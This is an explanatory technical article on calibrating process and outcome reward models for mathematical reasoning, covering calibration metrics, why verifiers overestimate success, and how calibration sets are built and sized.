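# Fine-tuning reward and verifier models for calibration: methods, transfer to harder problems, and limits

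## What does it mean for a verifier's score to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

A large language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its steps and then an answer. Because the model samples its text randomly, it can produce different solutions and answers to the same problem, and often some of them are right. A common way to find the right ones without an answer key is to use a verifier, a second model that scores solutions by how likely they are to be correct. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and many methods treat them as probabilities, for instance to decide how many solutions to sample for a problem.

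That use is justified if the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 succeed. Standard verifiers are often miscalibrated. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to correct this with a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples separate from the verifier's original training data. Some groups rescale the verifier's scores, and others train the verifier further, or fine-tune it.

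### Generators, verifiers and best-of-N

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe an early version of the recipe in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on grade-school math word problems, used it to sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a separate verifier on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score, a selection rule called best-of-N (here, N = 100).

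The labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Most work on calibration uses them despite this known weakness, so "success" below means only that the final answer is correct.

Researchers often call verifiers reward models because their scores can also serve as the reward for training a generator, which is then called a policy. An outcome reward model learns only from whether finished solutions reach the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a PRM on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied each solution's step scores into a single number, which is the probability that every step is correct if the step scores are sound.

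Human labels are expensive, so many later PRMs are trained on sampled continuations instead. A generator completes a partial solution several times, and the share of correct completions becomes the label. A PRM score can therefore represent either whether the steps so far are correct or how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer. These can differ widely on a hard problem, where a correct first line may earn a high score for correctness even though the generator has almost no chance of reaching the answer. Calibration studies treat the score as a forecast of the final outcome and evaluate PRMs on that basis, whatever they were originally trained to predict.

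### Success probability belongs to a prefix and a generator

A prefix is a question plus the reasoning steps written so far. For example, the question might be what remainder 7<sup>100</sup> leaves when divided by 5. One prefix adds the true step "powers of 7 leave remainders 2, 4, 3, 1, and then repeat", which leaves little work to do. Another might add the false claim that the pattern repeats every five powers. The generator is less likely to reach the correct answer from there, though it may still correct the mistake.

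Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a prefix as

$$p = \Pr(\text{the generator eventually reaches a correct answer} \mid q, x_{1:t}),$$

where *q* is the question and *x*<sub>1:t</sub> are the first *t* steps. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, write the definition so that it covers the empty prefix, a question with no steps at all. This case matters in practice, because a decision about how many solutions to sample has to come before the first one exists.

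Nobody can observe *p* directly, so the standard method is to sample *N* continuations of the prefix to a final answer, called rollouts, and estimate *p* as *K/N*, where *K* is the number that are correct. Park and colleagues used 8 rollouts per prefix, while Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, used 16 for their evaluation sets. These estimates are rough. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which for a prefix that succeeds half the time is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.125 with 16.

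Calibration is defined relative to a generator, because a prefix's success probability depends on the model that completes it. Qiao and colleagues write this probability as *q*<sup>π</sup>, where π is the generator's policy. In experiments by Park and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the same 500 problems in a single attempt on average, and Qwen-2.5-7B solved 80%, starting from the question alone, before any steps were written. A PRM receives the question and the steps as input but not the identity of the generator, so it gives each question the same score for both models. The average of those 500 scores cannot match both success rates. A claim that a verifier is calibrated therefore needs to specify the generator and, strictly, the sampling settings.

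Researchers can also choose the generator deliberately. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) measures a step's progress as the change in the likelihood of success under a "prover" policy, which may differ from the model being trained.

Calibration also depends on the generator when a verifier judges finished solutions, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). A finished answer is already right or wrong, with no continuation left to generate, but the generator determines which answers the verifier sees. A score of 0.8 may be accurate for one model's answers and far too high for those of another model whose wrong answers look more convincing.

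### Four measures of calibration error

Write *s* for a score. A verifier is perfectly calibrated, for a given generator and a given population of prefixes, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{score} = s\,] = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ it gives.}$$

Calibration is a condition on averages, so a verifier can be calibrated even if half of the prefixes it scores 0.5 are certain to succeed and the other half are certain to fail. In that case, the score is far from the true probability of success for every one of those prefixes.

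Real verifiers don't meet the condition exactly, and the common measures quantify the error differently. The invented example below has six prefixes with ten rollouts each. The last column is used later.

| Prefix | Score | Success rate | Score minus rate | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.36 |
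| E | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and success rate. With *n* prefixes, scores *s*<sub>i</sub> and measured rates *p*<sub>i</sub>,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - p_i)^2.$$

For the table, this gives (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/6 = 0.038. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so prefix D alone accounts for more than a third of the total.

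Overestimates are the more harmful error when scores govern how much effort a problem receives, because a problem that looks easy gets too few attempts. The positive Brier score counts only these:

$$\text{PosBrier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(s_i - p_i,\, 0)^2.$$

Prefix F drops out, and the result is 0.22/6 = 0.037. This is very close to the ordinary Brier score, so nearly all of this verifier's error comes from scores that are too high.

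Expected calibration error, or ECE, stays closer to the definition of calibration. It sorts the cases into bins by score, compares the average score with the average success rate inside each bin, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{s}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|.$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin *b*, and the barred letters are averages within that bin. Suppose there are two bins, one for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest. Prefixes A to D fall in the upper bin, with an average score of 0.75 and an average success rate of 0.55, a gap of 0.20. Prefixes E and F fall in the lower bin, with averages of 0.30 and 0.25, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 4/6 × 0.20 + 2/6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

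Average calibration error (ACE) uses the same gaps but weights every non-empty bin equally, which gives (0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125. It is useful when most of a verifier's scores fall in a narrow range, because ECE then mostly reflects calibration in that range. However, ACE is noisier, because a bin with three cases counts as much as a bin with three thousand.

In both binned measures, overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. The verifier overestimates E by 0.2 and underestimates F by 0.1, so the lower bin shows a gap of only 0.05. How much cancels depends on where the bin edges lie, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also notes. With ten bins of width 0.1, each of the six prefixes is alone in its bin, so nothing cancels and the same verifier's ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.18. Qiao and colleagues use ten bins, as do Agnihotri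 and Kapoor, while Ma and colleagues use twelve, so small differences in ECE between their papers mean little.

### Ranking is a separate property

Squaring every score in the table doesn't change their order, because all the scores are positive. If the six entries were candidate solutions to one problem, best-of-N would still pick the same one. But calibration improves overall, with the Brier score falling from 0.038 to 0.012 and the ECE, with two bins, from 0.15 to 0.05. Prefix F gets worse, because its score was already too low and squaring lowers it to 0.04. Park and colleagues note that any monotonic transformation of the true success probability preserves the ranking and changes the calibration, so a verifier can be excellent at choosing between solutions and still be badly wrong about how often they succeed.

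Ranking is measured separately, usually by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct case scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table represents 60 rollouts, 27 correct and 33 wrong, each assigned the score of its prefix. The AUROC is 0.72 for both the original scores and their squares. Even a verifier that output the exact success rates would reach only 0.73 here, because correct and incorrect rollouts often start from the same prefix and so share a score.

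A verifier can raise its AUROC over a mixed pool of questions by telling easy questions from hard ones, but this doesn't help with best-of-N, which compares solutions to one question. Agnihotri and Kapoor check for this by also comparing correct with incorrect answers at each level of difficulty.

A verifier with no ranking ability can still have an ECE of 0. The average success rate in the table is 0.45, so if the verifier gives every prefix a score of 0.45, all six fall into one bin whose average score equals its average success rate.

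| Prediction | Brier | Positive Brier | ECE (two bins) | ACE (two bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.72 |
| Squared scores | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 for every prefix | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The constant prediction fully meets the definition of calibration, but it is useless for choosing between two solutions or telling a promising problem from a hopeless one. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can unfairly favour such collapsed predictors. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but do not use it to decide any comparison, for the same reason.

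The Brier score does reveal the problem, since the constant ranks last of the three on it. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probability minimises it in expectation, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting the average instead. The positive Brier score does not have this property. The constant does better on it than the original scores do, and a verifier that gave 0 to everything would have a perfect positive Brier score. An ECE figure on its own is therefore weak evidence of a good verifier and needs to be reported with a Brier score and a ranking measure.

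Brier scores have a trap too. Some studies compare the verifier's scores with success rates from rollouts, as the formula above does, and others compare them with single outcomes, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a case with success probability *p* and outcome *y*, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-y)^2\bigr] = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The extra term *p*(1 − *p*) is the randomness of the outcome, which no verifier can remove. It averages 0.205 over the table, so the same verifier on the same rollouts has a Brier score of 0.038 against success rates and 0.243 against outcomes. Park et al., Ma et al. and Qiao et al. measure against success rates, while Agnihotri and Kapoor measure against right-or-wrong outcomes, so their Brier scores are on a different scale from the others. ECE is not affected, because the average outcome in a bin is the average success rate.

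The rates are estimates, so they still contain some of the same randomness. With eight rollouts per prefix, the unavoidable part of the Brier score falls to an eighth, about 0.026 for a mix of prefixes like the one in the table. Even a verifier that output the exact success probability for every prefix would score roughly that.

Results are safer to compare within a paper than across papers, because even two papers that follow the same convention can disagree. For the verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, without any calibration and with Llama-3.2-1B as the generator, Park and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.24 on the benchmark MATH500, and Ma and colleagues report 0.35.

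The word "calibrated" also has more than one meaning. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward calibrated when it gives a response's rank among the model's own responses to the same prompt, which is different from agreement with success rates.

### The test problems: MATH, MATH500 and AIME

Most of the calibration experiments use competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The main source is MATH, which has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems in seven subjects, at difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Lightman and colleagues later moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept 500, drawn uniformly at random, for evaluation. Those 500 are now a separate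 benchmark called MATH500.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, supplies the harder test. *ThinkSwitcher* (2025) places it between the AMC 10 and AMC 12, the contests open to most students, and the national olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two exams a year with 15 questions each, so the 2024 and 2025 exams together, which researchers abbreviate as AIME24-25, have 60 problems. (Ma and colleagues give a total of 90 for part of their work, because they count 30 questions in each of the two 2025 exams.)

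Park and colleagues build their calibration set from 500 problems in the MATH training set. MATH500 counts as in-distribution because its problems come from the same source, and AIME24-25 counts as out-of-distribution. But the calibration set may well contain a few old AIME questions, since Hendrycks and colleagues drew on past AIME exams when they assembled MATH and rated those problems at level 5. The two tests differ mainly in their mix of difficulty. Across Park and colleagues' six generators, which have between one and eight billion parameters, the success rate of a single attempt ranges from 23% to 80% on MATH500, with an average of about 60%, and from 0.4% to 14% on AIME24-25, with an average of about 7%.

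A drop that large is a severe test for any verifier adjusted on MATH. It is also a problem for a constant predictor, which has perfect ECE only if the average accuracy is known in advance. A constant score of 0.60 matches the average on MATH500 but would have an ECE of about 0.53 on AIME.

For the weakest generators, a tiny calibration error on AIME may reflect little more than the verifier having learned that the answer is nearly always wrong. Llama-3.2-1B solves an AIME problem in about one attempt out of 240, so a verifier that scored every question 0 would have an ECE of 0.004 and a Brier score no higher than that, without distinguishing any problem from any other. The sample is also small. A study can draw thousands of prefixes from AIME24-25, but they all come from 60 questions, and prefixes of the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

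## Why do off-the-shelf verifiers overestimate success?

Park and colleagues tested three PRMs as released: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval. They subtracted each prefix's measured success rate from its score, so a positive difference means the score was too high. The differences skewed positive for all three PRMs. Some clustered near 1, where the PRM gave a score close to 1 but the generator almost never succeeded. ReasonEval was better calibrated than the other two.

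The table gives the raw errors of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six generators. "Solved" is the success rate of a single attempt. DeepSeek made the two R1 models by training Llama and Qwen models on outputs of its stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Generator | MATH500: solved | Brier | ECE | AIME24-25: solved | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
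| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 9% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 14% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

On MATH500, overestimates account for between 71% and 92% of the Brier score, depending on the generator. Low success rates can't fully explain this, because overestimates still account for 84% of the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B, which solves 80% of the problems and so leaves little room for scores to be too high. On AIME the share is at least 96% for every generator, but this is less informative because scores can hardly be too low when the generator nearly always fails.

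Park and colleagues conclude that verifiers overestimate success more for weaker generators and on harder problems. Errors are larger on harder problems for every generator except Llama-3.2-1B, or five of the six. Weaker generators also have larger errors on MATH500, where the Brier score falls steadily as the success rate rises. On AIME, however, the order nearly reverses, and the most successful generator has the largest error.

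A likely reason is that the PRM's score depends on how convincing the steps sound. Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeds on AIME, so the PRM's ECE of 0.24 is roughly the average score it gives that model's prefixes, which is fairly low. R1-Qwen-7B presumably writes more convincing steps, and the PRM's scores for it exceed its success rates by about 0.5 on average. A stronger generator can therefore increase the overestimate on very hard problems, because its writing improves more than its success rate.

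### What the training labels measure

None of the three PRMs was trained on the quantity that a calibration test measures. To label the data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) collected solutions from Qwen's own mathematics models and had a model of the same series complete each partial solution eight times. They counted a step as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had used the same rule, with a fine-tuned LLemma-7B writing the completions.

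This rule inflates the labels even if nobody ever changes the generator. If the labelling generator succeeds from a prefix with probability *p*, the chance of a positive label is

$$1 - (1-p)^8.$$

That is 0.57 for *p* = 0.1 and 0.94 for *p* = 0.3. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would therefore score a prefix at 0.94 even when the labelling generator fails from it 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues chose the generous rule deliberately. They tried stricter thresholds, up to requiring more than seven successes out of eight, but the resulting PRMs were worse at best-of-8 selection and at finding the first wrong step. They also tried using the share of successful completions as the label, which is much closer to a success probability. After they cleaned the data, these labels did worse than the all-or-nothing ones. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so labeling a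 correct step 5/8 blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps.

The cleaning made the labels less like forecasts. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked every solution step by step, and Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if this model and the completions agreed on where the first error was. This left about half of their three million examples. The verifier trained on them detects mistakes well, as intended, but its scores are closer to grades for the work so far than to predictions of how it will end.

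Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness should not depend on the model that continues from it. They labelled steps using completions sampled from seven Qwen models, and these labels agreed with human judgements only 61% to 67% of the time. The models sometimes recovered from a wrong step or made a mistake after a correct one.

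Xie and colleagues treat it as label noise when a correct step is followed by a wrong final answer, or a wrong step by a correct one, and they built a method to remove that noise. A calibrated forecast has to include both cases. Step grades can be too low as forecasts because some generators notice and repair their own errors. But on a hard problem, correct opening steps are far more common than correct final answers, so reading grades as forecasts mostly overestimates success.

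The extreme case is a question with no solution steps, which contains nothing that could be wrong. In one experiment, Park and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's raw score for the bare question to decide how many attempts to make, allowing a single attempt only if the score was at least 0.99. The average was 1.04 attempts on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. At least 45 of the 60 AIME questions must therefore have scored 0.99 or more before the generator had written anything, although none of the six generators solves more than 14% of the 60 in one attempt.

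Training on step validity does not always produce scores this extreme. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) introduced ReasonEval, which scores whether a step is free of mistakes in calculation and logic, and separately whether it is redundant. With ReasonEval's raw scores, the same rule gave an average of almost ten attempts on AIME, which is still too few for these generators but much less overconfident. However, ReasonEval is poor at selecting solutions. When it picked the best of 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, accuracy was 53%, compared with 67% for a single attempt.

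### Preference scores have no fixed zero

Many reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled by which answer is better, rather than on answers labeled right or wrong. They output a score that can be any real number. A sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>), maps this score to a number between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested what happens when the sigmoid of a reward model's raw score is read as the probability that an answer is correct. They applied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers trained on 26 million preference pairs, to answers from four language models on mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following tasks. The sigmoid averaged 0.90, while 47% of the answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455, nearly all of it due to an overall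 upward shift in the estimates.

The standard training loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, shows why the level is unreliable. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, writes it for a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*<sup>w</sup> and a rejected answer *y*<sup>l</sup> as

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\bigr),$$

where *r* is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the two scores appears. Now add any amount *c*(*x*), which may vary from prompt to prompt, to every score:

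$$\bigl[r(x,y^w) + c(x)\bigr] - \bigl[r(x,y^l) + c(x)\bigr] = r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l).$$

The added amount cancels, so the loss is the same for every pair in the training data.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 3 and 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) = 0.88 is the model's probability that a rater prefers the first answer, not that the answer is correct. Applying the sigmoid to each score separately gives 0.95 and 0.73, as if both answers were probably correct. Subtracting 4 from both scores changes these values to 0.27 and 0.05, as if both were probably wrong. The difference and the loss stay the same, so the training data cannot determine which set of scores to use.

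The preferred answer may also be the better of two wrong ones, so an accurate preference doesn't show whether either answer is right. The same Skywork model scores the better answer higher 95% of the time on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, so its poor calibration is not a sign of poor training. The loss doesn't explain why its scores were too high, because it would equally have allowed scores that were too low.

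Unfinished solutions are another problem, because standard preference training uses only the score at the end of an answer. Nikulkov trained reward models this way from seven base models and tested how often they picked the better of two responses. They were right 84% to 94% of the time with the full responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time with just the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%. Such scores are little use for forecasting from a prefix whether a solution will succeed, and applying a function to them would not change that.

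### Two parts of the error

A PRM that did learn true success rates could still overestimate, because it would have learned them from a particular generator. Qiao and colleagues separate this effect from ordinary prediction error. Let π<sub>1</sub> be the generator that produced the rollouts for the training labels and π<sub>2</sub> the generator that the PRM scores in use. For a prefix *c* with score *r*(*c*), and with *q* as the success probability under each generator,

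$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{error about the labelling generator}} + \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{gap between the generators}}.$$

The equation holds because it subtracts *q*<sup>π₁</sup> and adds it back. It is useful because it shows which errors better training could remove. Qiao and colleagues call the two parts "PRM uncertainty" and "policy uncertainty", but the second is a real difference in ability and would remain even if the PRM had unlimited training data.

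Suppose the labelling generator reaches the right answer from some prefix 70% of the time and a smaller deployed generator does so 30% of the time. A PRM that has learned the labelling generator's success rate exactly gives the prefix a score of 0.7. Its error about the labelling generator is 0, but the gap between the two generators is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the score is 0.4 too high for the deployed generator. If the labels instead marked a prefix as correct whenever at least one of eight completions succeeded, the PRM would learn a score of almost 1. That would raise the error about the labelling generator to about 0.3 and the total error to about 0.7.

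A verifier can also underestimate success. If the deployed generator succeeded 90% of the time, the perfect PRM's score of 0.7 would be 0.2 too low. Overestimation is the usual result because, as Qiao and colleagues point out, the labels often come from a strong generator and the deployed generator is often weaker.

This fits part of the evidence from Park and colleagues. On MATH500, the PRM's error is smallest for Qwen-2.5-7B, a close relative of the models that produced the PRM's labels, and largest for Llama-3.2-1B. But the PRM's Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B nearly triples, from 0.10 on MATH500 to 0.29 on AIME. Because Qwen-2.5-7B is so similar to the labelling models, much of that increase probably comes from the first part of the error, including the effect of the generous labels.

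Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts on mathematics problems with images, such as geometry diagrams. To isolate the first, they trained a PRM on a large collection of labelled solutions and compared its scores with held-out labels from the same collection, which kept the generator the same. The errors varied but centred on zero for new examples from MathV360K, a source used in training. They were substantially larger for Geometry3K, which had been left out of training. Unfamiliar problems can therefore make a PRM's scores less accurate even when the generator doesn't change.

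In the second test they used a weak generator, InternVL2.5-2B, and measured how often it succeeded from each prefix. The PRM's scores were too high on average on UniGeo, another source in its training data, and more so on MathVision, which was unfamiliar. This test measures the total error under the weak generator, so isolating the gap between the two generators would require rollouts from the labelling generator on the same prefixes. The gap is still the natural explanation on UniGeo, because errors on familiar problems centred on zero in the first test. On MathVision the problems and the generator are both new to the PRM, so either could explain the larger overestimate.

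Overestimation also appeared with a larger generator. Qiao and colleagues used InternVL3-8B to write and complete the solutions when they compared a standard PRM with their own method, BayesianPRM, which is designed to reduce both parts of the error. The standard PRM had a Brier score of 0.20 on MathVision, and overestimates accounted for about 95% of it. On MathVista, another set of image-based problems, the Brier score was 0.17, and overestimates accounted for about 82% of it.

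## What goes into a calibration set, and how small can it be?

Correcting these overestimates requires a calibration set, which records how often the generator actually succeeds. Each entry contains text the verifier can score, either a partial answer with what happened when the generator finished it, or a finished answer with whether it was right. Depending on which kind of entry it uses, a set can take hundreds of thousands of model outputs to build or only a few dozen.

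### Building a set from rollouts

Park and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from the MATH training set. For each question, the generator wrote 8 independent solutions at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random its word choices are). They then cut each solution off after every step and had the generator write 8 new endings from each cut. Each prefix, meaning the solution up to the cut, was labeled with the fraction of its endings that reached the correct answer. If the first step is sound and 6 of the 8 endings are correct, that prefix gets the label 0.75. If the second step contains a mistake and only 1 of the 8 endings reaches the correct answer, the longer prefix gets 0.125.

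A typical solution in these experiments has 20 or more steps, so the total for one generator is about

$$500 \text{ questions} \times 8 \text{ solutions} \times 20 \text{ prefixes} \times 8 \text{ rollouts} = 640{,}000 \text{ rollouts}.$$

The 500 MATH questions yield 80,000 labelled prefixes. Labelling them takes 640,000 rollouts, but those that start late in a solution are short. If all steps are equally long, the rollouts contain about as much text as 300,000 complete solutions. That is still a lot of computation for 500 questions, but no human has to label anything because MATH comes with an answer key.

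The calibration set is small compared with the data used to train a verifier initially. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a public training collection for image-based problems that has 3.17 million labelled steps with 16 continuations each. The total is about 51 million continuations, 80 times as many as in the calibration set.

Agnihotri and Kapoor use a set that takes far less compute to label, because each finished answer only has to be checked against the answer key, with no rollouts. Their main experiments used 1,024 finished answers to MATH problems, each labelled right or wrong, and other tests used as few as 25.

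Such labels suit a verifier that judges finished answers. They are less informative about a prefix, because the outcome of the solution it came from is equivalent to a single rollout. A prefix with a success probability of 0.6 gets a label of either 0 or 1, which is right on average but very noisy.

### How noisy are the measured rates?

A rate *p* measured from *N* rollouts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. In the Brier score, the same noise leaves even a perfect verifier with an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. The table shows how both errors fall as *N* increases, and how many rollouts a set of 80,000 prefixes would need in total at each *N*.

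| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Standard error at *p* = 0.1 | Highest possible Brier floor | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 80,000 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.031 | 640,000 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 1.3 million |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 2.6 million |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 5.1 million |

With 8 rollouts, the noise floor is too low to explain the errors of uncalibrated verifiers. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, for instance, the raw Brier score was 0.41. The floor matters more once calibration has removed most of the error. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned the verifier for Llama-3.2-1B, its Brier score on MATH500 was 0.069. This generator solves 23% of those problems, and if its prefixes succeed about that often on average, the floor is at most 0.23 × 0.77/8 = 0.022. Up to a third of the remaining error could therefore be measurement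 noise, which a better verifier would not remove.

The noise does less harm in training than the standard errors suggest. The measured rate is correct on average, so a verifier trained to predict the mean can average the noise out over many similar prefixes. But it could also memorise the noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, warn of this and train on the count itself, *K* successes in *N* tries, instead of the ratio. Their loss treats 8 successes out of 16 as stronger evidence than 4 out of 8, although both ratios are 0.5. Averaging does not help a verifier that predicts percentiles, because the noise widens the spread it learns.

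Eight rollouts are least informative on very hard problems. A prefix with a success probability of 0.05 fails all 8 times in 66% of cases, and one with a probability of 0.01 does so in 92%. Both therefore usually get the label 0, even though the second needs five times as many attempts per success. With 64 rollouts, the chance of no success drops to 4% for the first prefix but is still 53% for the second. Ma and colleagues list this noise near zero as a limitation of their calibration, which they trained on the set from Park and colleagues.

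### Why questions count for more than prefixes

The 80,000 prefixes contain much less information than 80,000 unrelated examples would. All 160 prefixes for a question share its text, and neighbouring prefixes of the same solution differ by only one step. If the verifier overestimates one, it probably overestimates the other too.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. Suppose a set has *Q* questions with *m* prefixes each, and the verifier's errors on two prefixes of the same question have correlation ρ. For estimating an average error, the set is worth

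$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Qm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prefixes. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for these data, but a value of 0.5 serves as an illustration. The 80,000 prefixes are then worth about 990 independent ones. Labelling only every fifth step would cut the cost to 128,000 rollouts and the value only to 970. If the savings went into more questions, 2,500 in place of 500, the cost would be back at 640,000 rollouts and the set would be worth about 4,800. Even at ρ = 0.1 this trade makes the set about four times as informative. MATH has 7,500 training problems, so the questions exist.

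The formula covers averages, but fine-tuning has to learn more than an average. For example, the verifier has to learn how the chance of success changes over the course of a solution, and extra prefixes help with that. It also has to learn which kinds of question the generator tends to get wrong, and 500 questions are too few to show this well. MATH has seven subjects and five difficulty levels, so 500 questions come to about 14 for each combination, and more rollouts per prefix would not increase that number.

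Because prefixes of the same question are so similar, they all have to go in either the training set or the test set. If prefixes were split at random, almost every test prefix would have similar ones in the training set. A verifier could then score well by memorising how often the generator solves each question, and still fail on new questions.

Ma and colleagues train on 80% of the 500 questions in MATH500 and hold out the other 20%. However, they report calibration errors over the full set, including the questions they trained on, so these figures probably understate their method's error on new questions. Their AIME results don't have this problem. Park and colleagues avoid the problem on both benchmarks, because they calibrate on MATH's training problems and MATH500 comes from its test problems.

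Agnihotri and Kapoor also split by question, and repeated their offline comparisons over 20 random half-and-half splits. But they found that the calibration set for their reinforcement learning runs accidentally included 8 MATH500 problems, and reported the MATH500 results with and without them.

### What is known about set size

Park and colleagues did not test how their results depend on the number of questions or rollouts. The most direct evidence on set size comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor, who fitted the same two-parameter correction with different numbers of right-or-wrong labels from PPE, a collection of language model answers in five domains. The two verifiers were the Skywork preference model and their own FxAI-DM, a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives probabilities for a fixed list of options.

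| Verifier | Brier score, 100 labels | Brier score, 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 | 0.210 |

A hundred labels are enough because there are few parameters to estimate. Sixteen times as many labels improved the Brier score by only 0.005 in one case and 0.007 in the other. As a rule of thumb in regression, estimating *k* parameters from *n* labels adds roughly *k*σ²/*n* to the expected squared error, where σ² is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. For FxAI-DM, with two parameters and σ² near 0.18, that is about 0.0036 at 100 labels and 0.0002 at 1,600.

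They also tried a more flexible correction with 1,600 labels, training a new output layer on the verifier's internal activations. This barely improved the Brier score for FxAI-DM (0.178 against 0.179), but for Qwen3.8-27B, the ordinary language model it is built on, the score fell from 0.217 to 0.198. A larger set can therefore help if the model's activations contain information missing from the original scores and the method has enough parameters to recover it.

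Small sets can also calibrate scores for single steps. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, 100 labelled solutions were enough to lower the ECE of Qwen3.8-27B's step scores from 0.211 to 0.015. Each solution has about five steps, so the correction used roughly 500 step labels. But these labels record whether a step is correct, and a verifier calibrated on them can still badly misjudge the chance that the solution will succeed.

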